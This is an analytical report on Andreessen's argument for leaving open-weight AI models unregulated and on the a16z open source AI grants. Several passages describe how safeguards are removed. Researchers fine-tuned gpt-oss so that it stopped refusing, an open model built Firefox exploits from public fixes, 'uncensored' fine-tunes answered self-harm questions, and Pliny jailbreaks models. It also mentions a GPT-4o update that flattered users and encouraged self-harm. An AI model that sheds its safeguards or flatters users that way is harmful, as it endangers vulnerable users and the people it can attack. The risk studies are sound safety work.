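# Marc Andreessen's case for unrestricted open-source AI, and the a16z open source AI grants

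## What does Marc Andreessen want the law to say about open-source AI?

Since June 2023, Marc Andreessen has argued that anyone should be free to publish, change and use open-source AI models. He wants the law to punish people who misuse the models and leave development alone. Andreessen runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which he co-founded with Ben Horowitz. He earlier co-created Mosaic, the web browser that grew into Netscape, at the University of Illinois, as Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* recounts. Mosaic was the first widely used browser, and AOL bought Netscape, the company he co-founded, for $4.2 billion in 1999, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

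Andreessen has a financial interest in the question. His firm, a16z, has backed Elon Musk's xAI, Character.AI and Mistral AI, TechCrunch (2024) reported. Mistral, a French developer, made its name with models that anyone can download. Andreessen called it "the leading open-source AI company right now" in a January 2024 on-stage interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler, *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, 2024). His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is relevant because he explains much of the support for AI regulation by asking who stands to gain from it.

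### What "open" means

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and other people can use it only through the developer's service or a partner's. If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, which is also how Microsoft (2026) uses the term in a public letter on the subject. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves.

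Open source is an older and stricter idea. In software it means that the source code is public and that anyone may use, study, modify and share it, the four freedoms listed in a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. Weights fit that definition badly because, although anyone can use, modify and share a file of numbers, it is hard to study how the numbers came about without knowing what went into the training. So the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that keeps the standard definition of open-source software, also asks AI developers for their code and for information about their training data. Hardly any developers provide both. The browser maker Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data information the definition asks for. Fully open models are rare, though Mozilla points to a Swiss public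 consortium that released its weights, data and training code.

Andreessen, like most of the press, uses "open source" for all of this, but in practice he is mostly defending open-weight models.

The developer of a closed model controls access to it, so a legislature can order the developer to refuse requests, keep logs and cut off accounts. Once a developer has posted a model's weights, nobody has that control, and nobody can recall the copies. A government worried about misuse must then either set conditions before release or act against the people who do harm, and Andreessen wants it to do only the latter.

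### The 2023 essay and the Senate statement

Andreessen set out his reasons in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He dismisses four of five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, wreck society, take all the jobs or cause ruinous inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile states to do harm.

He argues that this does not justify restricting the technology, because AI consists of "math and code" and, unlike plutonium, is easy to obtain. In the copy of the essay on a16z's site, he adds that free courses and good open-source implementations are already everywhere, and that stopping the spread would require a government to watch every computer.

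Andreessen proposes two other remedies. The first is to enforce existing law. Breaking into the Pentagon's systems, stealing from a bank and making a bioweapon are crimes whether or not the criminal used AI, so he says the authorities should prevent what they can and prosecute the rest. He knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was not already illegal, and if someone finds one, he writes, "we ban that use". The second is to use AI for defence. Any capability that helps an attacker should also help the people whose job is to stop attacks, so he wants AI used in cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. How well that reasoning applies to a model anyone can download is a separate question.

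The essay closes with a plan of five points:

1. Big AI companies may build as fast as they can, but the government must not shield them from competition.
2. Startups may do the same. They should face no state-protected rivals and get no state help either.
3. Open-source AI may spread and compete with both.
4. Governments and companies together use AI to strengthen society's defences in each area of risk, and also against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
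5. The United States and its allies put companies, scientists and governments to work on beating China in AI.

On the third point, Andreessen writes that open source AI "should be allowed to freely proliferate" and that there "should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever." His reason is that even where open models lose to commercial ones, students anywhere can learn from them and people without money can still get the technology.

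On 24 October 2023 Andreessen put his case to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed sessions that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, convened so that senators could hear from industry, researchers and critics. In his written statement, he again sets out a five-point plan and calls for open source to "freely proliferate". He drops the earlier sentence about regulatory barriers and argues instead that the development of open-source AI should stay unregulated and that existing criminal law should deal with misuse.

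This second version is easier to turn into law. Read literally, "no regulatory barriers whatsoever" would rule out a rule on how a hospital uses a downloaded model, and Andreessen can hardly have meant that, since in the same essay he is ready to ban harmful uses. The Senate wording puts the line where the rest of the essay puts it, between making a model and doing something with it. He gave Cowen the short form three months later: "don't regulate the technology", regulate the use cases. His example was medicine. A company that designs a drug with AI needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) just like any other drug company. He would treat AI as the country has treated microchips, operating systems and databases. (Microchips are an awkward choice, since Washington had been restricting exports of advanced ones to China since October 2022.)

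The state would still enforce the criminal law, keep its existing regulators for medicine and other fields, ban new harmful uses as they appear, and build defences. Andreessen said on Conversations with Tyler that the FDA should use AI to evaluate new drugs, and that agencies should use it to work through public comments. He also wants the government to work with industry on China. But keeping development unregulated seems to mean that no agency could license a model, require tests before its release or stop a developer from publishing it.

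Criminal law applies to people who use AI to commit crimes, but Andreessen does not say in the essay whether a developer who posted the weights should be liable in civil court when somebody uses them to do damage. For open models, that may be the most important question.

He is also not an absolutist about what a model may produce. He grants that every country bans some content, and that any technology that generates speech will operate under some restrictions. But he worries that once a framework for restricting even the worst material exists, agencies and pressure groups will keep widening it, a slippery slope he calls "an inevitability".

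### Why he rejects even light rules on development

Andreessen argues against even a modest duty on developers, one that a small team could meet, using a theory of how regulation gets made that he borrows from economists' accounts of alcohol prohibition. In this theory, "Baptists" sincerely believe a new rule will prevent disaster, while "bootleggers" back the same rule because they will profit from it. *Why AI Will Save the World* casts people who fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists, and chief executives who would like a government-approved cartel, protected from startups and open source, as the bootleggers. He argues that the bootleggers usually win and that the result is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with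 banks that were "too big to fail". By his account, those banks are now much larger.

Open source has a particular place in this theory. Andreessen told Fortune (2023) that July that the lobbying for AI rules was worse than the usual attempt to keep startups out, because "it's also to try to protect them against open-source", where "them" means the big companies. An op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, which a16z republished on its site, describes how this could work. Suppose the rules apply only above some level of capability. Large companies can then praise open models and make use of them while the models are weak, knowing that the requirements will take effect once an open model is good enough to compete. The op-ed's example of a company that once used security as a weapon against open-source rivals is Microsoft, which questioned the safety of the Linux operating system in the 1990s and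 early 2000s. (Andreessen signed a joint policy statement with Microsoft's leaders in November 2024.)

In July 2024, Andreessen widened the complaint beyond AI. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the number one threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups and small technology companies.

### From the Biden order to the 2024 meetings

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, six days after the Senate session. The order did little about open models beyond naming their risks and benefits and directing the Commerce Department to write a report, according to *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

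a16z's leaders objected all the same. Within days Andreessen and Horowitz had both signed a letter to Biden about it. Another signatory, the engineer Colin McNamara, summarised the complaint: the order's definitions were so broad that they threatened to choke open-source development, as McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, put it in a post supporting the letter. Horowitz went further in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Parts of the order, he said, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", and he included its approach to open-source software.

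Andreessen sounded much calmer when Cowen asked him on 30 January 2024, a week before the Axios piece came out, for the best and worst of Biden's order. He said the best thing was that "it didn't overtly attempt to kill AI", and he found its actual directives "quite benign". He objected that it encouraged some fifteen agencies, many without explicit authority in the field, to claim AI as their business "in undefined ways", and he expected a long period of confusion. When Cowen asked him about open source, he talked about computer security and did not mention the order. The charge that the order threatened open models therefore comes mainly from Horowitz and from the letter, which Andreessen signed.

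In 2024, California debated SB 1047, a safety bill for developers of the most powerful AI models. Fortune (2024) reported that the computer scientist Dawn Song, who spoke about AI regulation that December alongside a16z's Martin Casado, was concerned about how the fight had fragmented the AI community. Musk, whose company xAI had received investment from a16z, supported the bill.

Andreessen's most serious accusation against the Biden administration is that officials discouraged him from investing in AI in private meetings in 2024 and told him outright, "don't fund AI startups". He made it in an interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press after that year's election. TechCrunch, reporting the interview, noted that nobody knew whom he had met or how they would recall the conversation, and that the administration's public measures were less drastic than the ones he described. The account is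 one participant's recollection, and he gave it as a declared opponent of the administration who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer and given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting him. The Free Press also disclosed that Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in it. The remark, as reported, is about AI startups in general, so it applies to open models only insofar as startups make them.

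Still, he changed his mind during 2024. In January he credited the order with not trying to kill AI. Late that year, The Free Press introduced the interview as his account of how Biden "tried to kill tech and control AI". The meetings would explain the change if they went as he says.

His colleagues came to adopt the later, harsher account. In August 2025, the a16z partners Casado and Anjney Midha discussed the period on the firm's podcast. The summary in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) describes a shift from "executive orders that chilled innovation" to an AI Action Plan with open source at its centre.

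### His latest remarks on open models

The firm was still campaigning in July 2026, when it joined Microsoft, Meta and some twenty other signatories in asking US policymakers to protect open-weight models, according to AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026). Andreessen's own recent views come from interviews. In February 2026 he spoke with Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, for The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026). The episode's description lists why open source complicates competition between the United States and China as one of their topics. Its introduction, written by the show and not by Andreessen, describes Chinese open-source models as months behind the American labs at a fraction of the cost.

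He said more about openness itself in August 2025, on the technology talk show TBPN. TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025) paraphrases his remarks, so the emphasis may not be exactly his. According to this account, open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, and auditing them is a worldwide problem because people can download the models but cannot see what went into their training. Andreessen predicted that this would push developers to release their training data along with the weights. In 2023 he had asked only that open source be left alone. Now he conceded that published weights are not enough for an outsider to check a model, although he expected developers to fix this themselves and did not call for a rule. A year later, none of the developers behind the sixteen releases Mozilla examined had published even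 the recipe for their data.

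## Do his arguments for leaving open models unregulated hold up?

Andreessen and his firm give five main reasons for leaving open models unregulated: public scrutiny makes open systems secure, safety rules would entrench large companies, students and universities would lose access, the law already punishes misuse while AI improves defence, and America has to stay ahead of China. These reasons are mostly independent, so if one is wrong, the others could still be right.

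### Public scrutiny

The security argument comes from open-source software. When source code is public, many people look for flaws and somebody fixes the ones they find, so the system becomes safer than one whose owner relies on secrecy. Open models are public too, so they should also become safer.

The premise about software is reasonable, but the step from code to weights is weak. A programmer who reads a source file can find the line that causes a fault and send in a correction. The weights of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in late summer 2026, are 320 billion numbers, going by the size given in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and no single number is the bug. A repair also has to reach people. Most Linux users want a security fix and will install it, but someone misusing a model will just keep the old copy.

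Andreessen claimed in 2023 that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining models. If it had, the comparison with software would be much stronger, because an inspector could read a model roughly as a programmer reads code. Later research doesn't support his claim. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out sixteen unsolved problems and write that a predictive theory of the capabilities that emerge in the best models "remains elusive". Such a theory would cover how capabilities arise from training, which isn't quite the same as explaining a given answer, but a field that could reliably explain answers would probably not be stuck on how capabilities arise.

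The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into a smaller version of the problem in its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its testers had GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model stalled partway, and the testers couldn't tell from the runs whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

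A better version of the argument is that outsiders need weights to learn how models work. Casper and colleagues point out that when DeepSeek released R1, independent safety researchers gained a model close to the frontier to study. This is a good reason to publish weights, but it assumes that nobody can fully explain these models yet.

### Rules and large companies

Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture applies to AI only if compliance costs fall hardest on small developers and the companies asking for rules want protection.

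The claim about costs is plausible. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested what a determined attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). If a law required a similar test before every release, OpenAI could afford it but a university laboratory could not. Anjney Midha, the a16z partner, has made a related complaint about state laws, saying that researchers should be pushing the frontier, not navigating "50 different pieces of legislation" (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'*).

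Closed developers do have a commercial motive to warn about open models, which undercut them on price. AISI found that a long test run costing about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some of the loudest warnings come from these developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 about open-weight models with strong hacking skills, and Anthropic published a critical study of GLM-5.3 the next month. But AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sell no models. Their tests also put Chinese open models only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so the warnings need an answer whatever the closed developers' motives are.

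Whether a rule entrenches anyone also depends on how legislators write it. They could exempt all but the most capable models. According to The Wall Street Journal op-ed, though, such a threshold would apply to open models just when they became good enough to compete. This objection has some merit, but an open model that can compete with the best closed ones also has the most potential for harm.

So far, the burden in the United States has fallen on closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but leaves out open ones. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks so that vetted security partners could test the model, and the short delay evidently didn't ruin the company. A licensing regime could be a far heavier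 burden, but Andreessen's main evidence about how one would turn out is still Dodd-Frank, a single law from another industry.

### Students and universities

Students and most academics can't train large models themselves, so without open models they would have to study AI through someone else's service. AISI says they would lose the ability to run a model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Having a fixed version matters a good deal in science because other people need to repeat an experiment on the same model. People outside universities benefit too. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model on a phone with no signal.

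Most of this work doesn't need the most powerful models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, looks at the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Some are about 400 times larger than others. A rule that covered only the most capable models wouldn't affect the cassava app. So the access argument strongly supports leaving nearly all open models unregulated, but it gives less support for exempting the handful that worry governments.

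Safety researchers do want that handful. The developer could give vetted laboratories early access, and Casper and colleagues count staged release among the methods worth developing. But someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a student in Nairobi is unlikely to be among the first to get access.

Publishing a large model's weights doesn't make it affordable for a student to run. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common obstacle was the cost of computing and infrastructure, which 27% named. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

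### Criminal law and defence

Andreessen's two remedies for misuse, existing criminal law and AI-assisted defence, are harder to apply to a model that anyone can download. Criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done and to people the police can identify and reach. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These tools have spread even though making such material is already a serious crime in many countries.

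A developer can also fix a closed model after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't withdraw gpt-oss this way once the weights were out. Anyone with an open model's weights can train away its safeguards, so they offer weak protection. Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

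To estimate how much danger an open release of gpt-oss would add, Wallace and colleagues altered the model as an attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general ability, and then trained it further in biology and hacking. On four internal biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from open models already available.

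OpenAI had an interest in that answer because it wanted to release the model, but the test design looks fairly conservative. The researchers altered their own model to make it as dangerous as they could and left the rival open models as they were. Comparing each release only with the open models already out is a bigger problem, because every small increase in risk passes while the total keeps rising. The result is also dated. In August 2025, the researchers judged that the best models were still well below the level of expert hackers.

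Fourteen months later, researchers at Epoch AI got a much less reassuring result when they tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix some time before the fix reaches users. The team gave the model up to 48 hours to turn that code into a working attack, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing each. None of the services they used to run the model refused or intervened. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including setting up a realistic test environment, and similar attempts on Chrome failed after the team had spent roughly the same amount. The team makes no claim about whether open models favour attackers overall.

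Andreessen could fairly reply that the same work helped the defence. The team reported a flaw that the latest attacks had depended on, and Mozilla fixed it. Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. But attackers can move faster than defenders. An attacker needs one route in, while Mozilla has to get each fix to about 200 million users. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly.

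The largest defensive success in this material also came from a closed model. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They had that head start because attackers couldn't download the model. (This is Anthropic's account of its own programme.)

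The best evidence for Andreessen's position is that the predicted disaster hasn't happened. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn of 2026 that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being "nervous about it". He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. This is true of the Firefox result, where an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page. But a couple of months is a short trial for a release that nobody can undo, and *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety.

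Andreessen is right that criminal law and better defence are both necessary, but they don't seem to be enough for the most capable open models, because both work better when defenders have time to prepare.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The time defenders get depends largely on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. At the end of 2026, that lag is about three months overall. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open models on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer.

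The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. The model scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between closed models from March and April, while the leaders scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also predates the November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

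These numbers are less reliable than they look. In July, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February in cybersecurity but only one from December in overall ability, so its lag was shorter in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

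The short lag between closed and open models helps Andreessen's case. Users give up little by choosing an open model, so open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones. Keeping a capability closed also delays its release in an open model by only a few months.

Whatever a closed model can do in June, an open model that people can download without the safeguards can probably do by Christmas. If the June model can break into browsers, browser makers have until Christmas to prepare. A longer lag would make open models less worrying but also less useful, so anyone who wants them to nearly match the best closed models has to accept nearly as much danger.

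### The China argument

In 2023 this argument was about speed. Andreessen wrote, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He believed that Beijing saw AI as a way to control its population and intended to spread that system abroad, so the West had to build as fast as it could. The argument gave open source no special role. If anything, open source was a problem for it, because anyone in Beijing can download weights that a California company publishes.

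Then Chinese developers took the lead in open weights. Midha, a partner at a16z, said in Riyadh in October 2025 that, apart from Mistral and a few small American models, open source was "really China's game right now". He conceded that the speed of open development wasn't "looking great for the United States and its allies", but he expected a wave of American open-weight models within three to five months. More than a year later, the best American open-weight model is still about three months behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's measure. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

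Andreessen has since warned about a world that runs on Chinese software. He now argues, roughly, that companies and governments everywhere will build on whatever good model they can download. If there is no good American one, they will take a Chinese one, and China will gain influence over everything built on it. On this reasoning, the US government shouldn't hold American open models back. This is a stronger case for open source than the 2023 version, because a closed American model can't fully replace one that people can own.

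It isn't clear what the influence would consist of, though. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines sends no data to Beijing, and Beijing can't switch the model off. The danger would have to be something in the weights, such as a political slant or hidden behaviour that outsiders have failed to find. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's security argument, because if public scrutiny made open models trustworthy, it would make the Chinese ones trustworthy too.

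The China argument can also support restrictions. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to US national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights. Someone who accepts this assessment might want to ban those models, as some in Washington proposed in 2026. A ban would be a regulatory barrier to open source.

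Andreessen's best argument against rules that bind only American developers may be that such rules can't stop foreign developers from publishing open models. An American licensing law would have applied to gpt-oss and Ergo but could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. As long as American open models trail Chinese ones, publishing another American model gives attackers little that they don't already have. The argument would lose most of its force if American open models took the lead, as he hopes they will.

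### What he stands to gain

Early investors in AI like Andreessen are among those who stand to gain most from it, as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* pointed out in October 2023. But not all of his firm's stakes favour open models. Besides Mistral, it has backed xAI, whose Grok 4.5 is closed. Andreessen joined the board of Meta, then called Facebook, in 2008. Meta later became a leading publisher of open weights, and its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed frontier at launch, by Raschka's count. Andreessen was therefore a director of a company with a direct stake in the freedom to publish weights when he wrote his 2023 essay.

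The firm also gains indirectly from open models, because they push prices down, which helps startups that build products on top of AI models. But lower prices hurt a16z's investments in closed developers. Nearly all of these companies would rather not apply for a licence, so Andreessen's interests predict his opposition to rules on development better than they predict his enthusiasm for open source.

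By his own test, Andreessen is a "bootlegger", someone who stands to profit from the policy he argues for, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic. His financial interest matters less for whether Firefox is safe or whether students need model weights, because other people can check those claims. It matters more for claims that rest mainly on his word, such as his account of the 2024 meetings with Biden's officials.

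## What have the a16z open source AI grants paid for?

Besides buying stakes in AI companies, a16z has given money to people who build open-source AI tools, without taking shares in return. a16z's Matt Bornstein and Rajko Radovanovic announced the programme on 30 August 2023, less than three months after Andreessen published his essay. The firm has made 23 awards since then, most of them for software that people need to adapt, run and test models.

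### The terms

Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) begin *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* with the belief that AI "has the power to save the world", an echo of the essay's title. Their practical reason for the grants is that hundreds of individuals and small teams were improving open models but often couldn't afford to finish the work or keep it going. Even fine-tuning takes a lot of time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and larger models need more.

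a16z gets no shares for the money, and no SAFE note either (a common startup contract that turns into shares later). Eric Hartford, one of the first recipients, explained his terms to a reporter for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. The firm paid for the computing his project needed and had no control over it. It could decide only whether he should thank it when he released the model. a16z also planned a dinner for the recipients, he said, "in hopes that some startup ideas may spark".

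Bornstein and Radovanovic don't say how much they give, how they choose recipients or how a developer might apply. Other funders are more open. AI Grant, a programme created by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, advertised $10,000 to $100,000 for each open-source project and took applications. Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* (2025) names ten winners of the company's Llama Impact Grants and puts the total at over $1.5 million. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell what a16z's programme costs or whether the money is well spent.

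### The three batches

a16z made eight awards in August 2023, and Jack Clark listed the projects in *Import AI 339*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Seven more followed that December, mainly for language-model tools and for AI that works with images, as Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) explain in *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants*. The news site Best of AI names the December recipients. Eighteen months later came another eight, which Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) describe in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*. The firm doesn't seem to have announced a fourth batch.

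| Batch | Recipient | Work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Eric Hartford | "Uncensored" fine-tuned models |
| | oobabooga | Interface for running models on one's own computer |
| | vLLM team | Software for serving models to many users |
| | Five others | Instruction tuning, synthetic training data, models for particular industries, quantization, new fine-tuned models |
| December 2023 | Common Crawl | Free archive of web pages, much used for training |
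| | Axolotl (Wing Lian) | Fine-tuning tool |
| | SkyPilot | Tool for running AI jobs on cloud services |
| | LMSys (Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang, Ying Sheng) | The Vicuna model and the Chatbot Arena rankings |
| | LLaVA (Haotian Liu) | Model that answers questions about images |
| | Deforum (Huemin) | AI animation |
| | Lucidrains | Open code for models described in research papers |
| June 2025 | SGLang (Ying Sheng, Lianmin Zheng) | Software for serving models to many users |
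| | Ostris (Jaret Burkett) | Tools for training image models on home hardware |
| | Open WebUI (Timothy Jaeryang Baek) | Self-hosted AI platform that works offline |
| | SWE-Bench and SWE-Agent (John Yang, Carlos E. Jimenez, Alexander Wettig) | A programming test for models, and an AI programmer |
| | ARC Prize (Greg Kamradt) | Reasoning test |
| | Andy Ayrey | Semi-autonomous chatbots |
| | Pliny | Testing the limits of models with prompts |
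| | Janus | Experiments with the behaviour of models |

Zheng and Sheng appear twice, for different projects. The programme was for open-source developers in 2023, but by 2025 Radovanovic and Bornstein were describing it more broadly as support for AI development "outside of the major labs", which can include people who probe models without publishing any.

### What the projects do

After its main training, a language model simply continues whatever text it gets, so a question may produce more questions. Instruction tuning fixes this by fine-tuning the model on many example requests paired with good answers. Writing the examples by hand is expensive, so developers often use synthetic data, in which another model wrote the answers. This is a form of distillation, and some open models depend on closed ones for it. LMSys, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built Vicuna from Meta's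 LLaMA and trained it partly on conversations people had with ChatGPT, according to *Building the Future*, an article by Balkansky and Reeder from the venture firm Sequoia.

Inference means running a finished model, and memory often limits it. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far to avoid computing them again. Older software tended to reserve one continuous block of memory for each answer, and most of that space stayed empty. The vLLM team borrowed an idea from operating systems and allocated memory in small pages as each answer grew. That brought the waste close to zero, according to ZhenFund, an investor that donated to the project. More answers then fit on a GPU at once, and each one costs less.

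Quantization makes the model itself smaller by storing each weight less precisely. Take a model with 70 billion weights:

- At 16 bits per weight, it needs 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or about 140 GB.
- At 4 bits per weight, it needs 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or about 35 GB.

A typical data-centre GPU in 2023 had 80 GB of memory, so the first version needed two and the second needed only one. The second can also run, slowly, from the main memory of a well-equipped desktop computer.

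Storing weights in fewer bits means rounding them. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, but four bits can represent only 16. One common method splits the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. With a scale of 0.1, the software stores 0.234 as 2 and reads it back as 0.2. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 35 GB file to about 39 GB. The rounding usually makes the model a little worse, but many more people can run the smaller file. By September 2023, a developer called TheBloke had become the unofficial first stop for free quantized models, according to *theBloke's Impact* by the blogger maddes8cht (2023).

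Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. SWE-Bench gives a model real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and runs tests to see whether its fix works. The ARC Prize uses puzzles that a model can't solve by remembering answers. In Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes are used to rank the models.

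### "Uncensored" models and the testers of limits

Developers usually train chat models to refuse some requests, but Hartford fine-tuned open models to refuse far fewer. A week after a16z announced the grants, 404 Media reported that two of his models had answered questions that ChatGPT refused, about self-harm and the persecution of minorities, although one model gave warnings first. This can't have surprised the firm, since Bornstein and Radovanovic had listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work that advance the field.

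Hartford argues that the information is already in the underlying model, and that whoever runs a service should decide what it refuses. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then each have a model that follows its own rules. This is sensible for organisations, but a person running the model at home is both provider and user, and can choose to have no rules at all. Refusals are also useful even if the information is already in the model, because they make it harder to get out. In 2023 the people most at risk were probably vulnerable users. A model that can write working attacks on browsers also threatens other people if it has no safeguards.

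Radovanovic and Bornstein praise three 2025 grantees, Ayrey, Pliny and Janus, for work that often reveals unexpected capabilities. Pliny is best known for writing prompts that get models past their safeguards and for publishing the results. This shows developers, but also everyone else, where the safeguards fail. Developers can fix closed models after release but not open ones, so these grants from an open-source programme may do more for the safety of closed models than of open ones.

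Almost a year before his a16z grant, Ayrey received money from Andreessen himself, separately from the programme. On 9 July 2024 Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot of Ayrey's that posts on X, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. The description of a podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *Truth Terminal*, presents the payment as Andreessen's own decision and calls the bot autonomous. But Ayrey, who confirmed the payment, said that he checked the bot's posts before they went out, as IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* (2024) reported. An anonymous developer later created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, the bot endorsed it, and its valuation reached $300 million. These events had little to do with open-source AI.

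### Clark's "culture war"

Clark saw the first grants as a move in an "AI culture war". In his account, one side wants to make AI safe by controlling it centrally and the other by spreading models and tools widely. He wrote that a16z had joined the second side, and that the grants would help it "portray itself as being on the side of the 'little guy'" in coming debates about power over AI.

Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he was describing an opponent. But he was right about the slogan, because ten months later Andreessen and Horowitz were campaigning for "Little Tech".

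His reading doesn't rule out the reason a16z gave, which fits most of the recipients better. Few politicians will have heard of Axolotl or vLLM, so funding them was a better way to help developers than to win a public argument. The grant for uncensored models looks most like taking a side in a culture war.

### From grants to investments

Members of at least three funded teams went on to found companies, and a16z invested in two of them.

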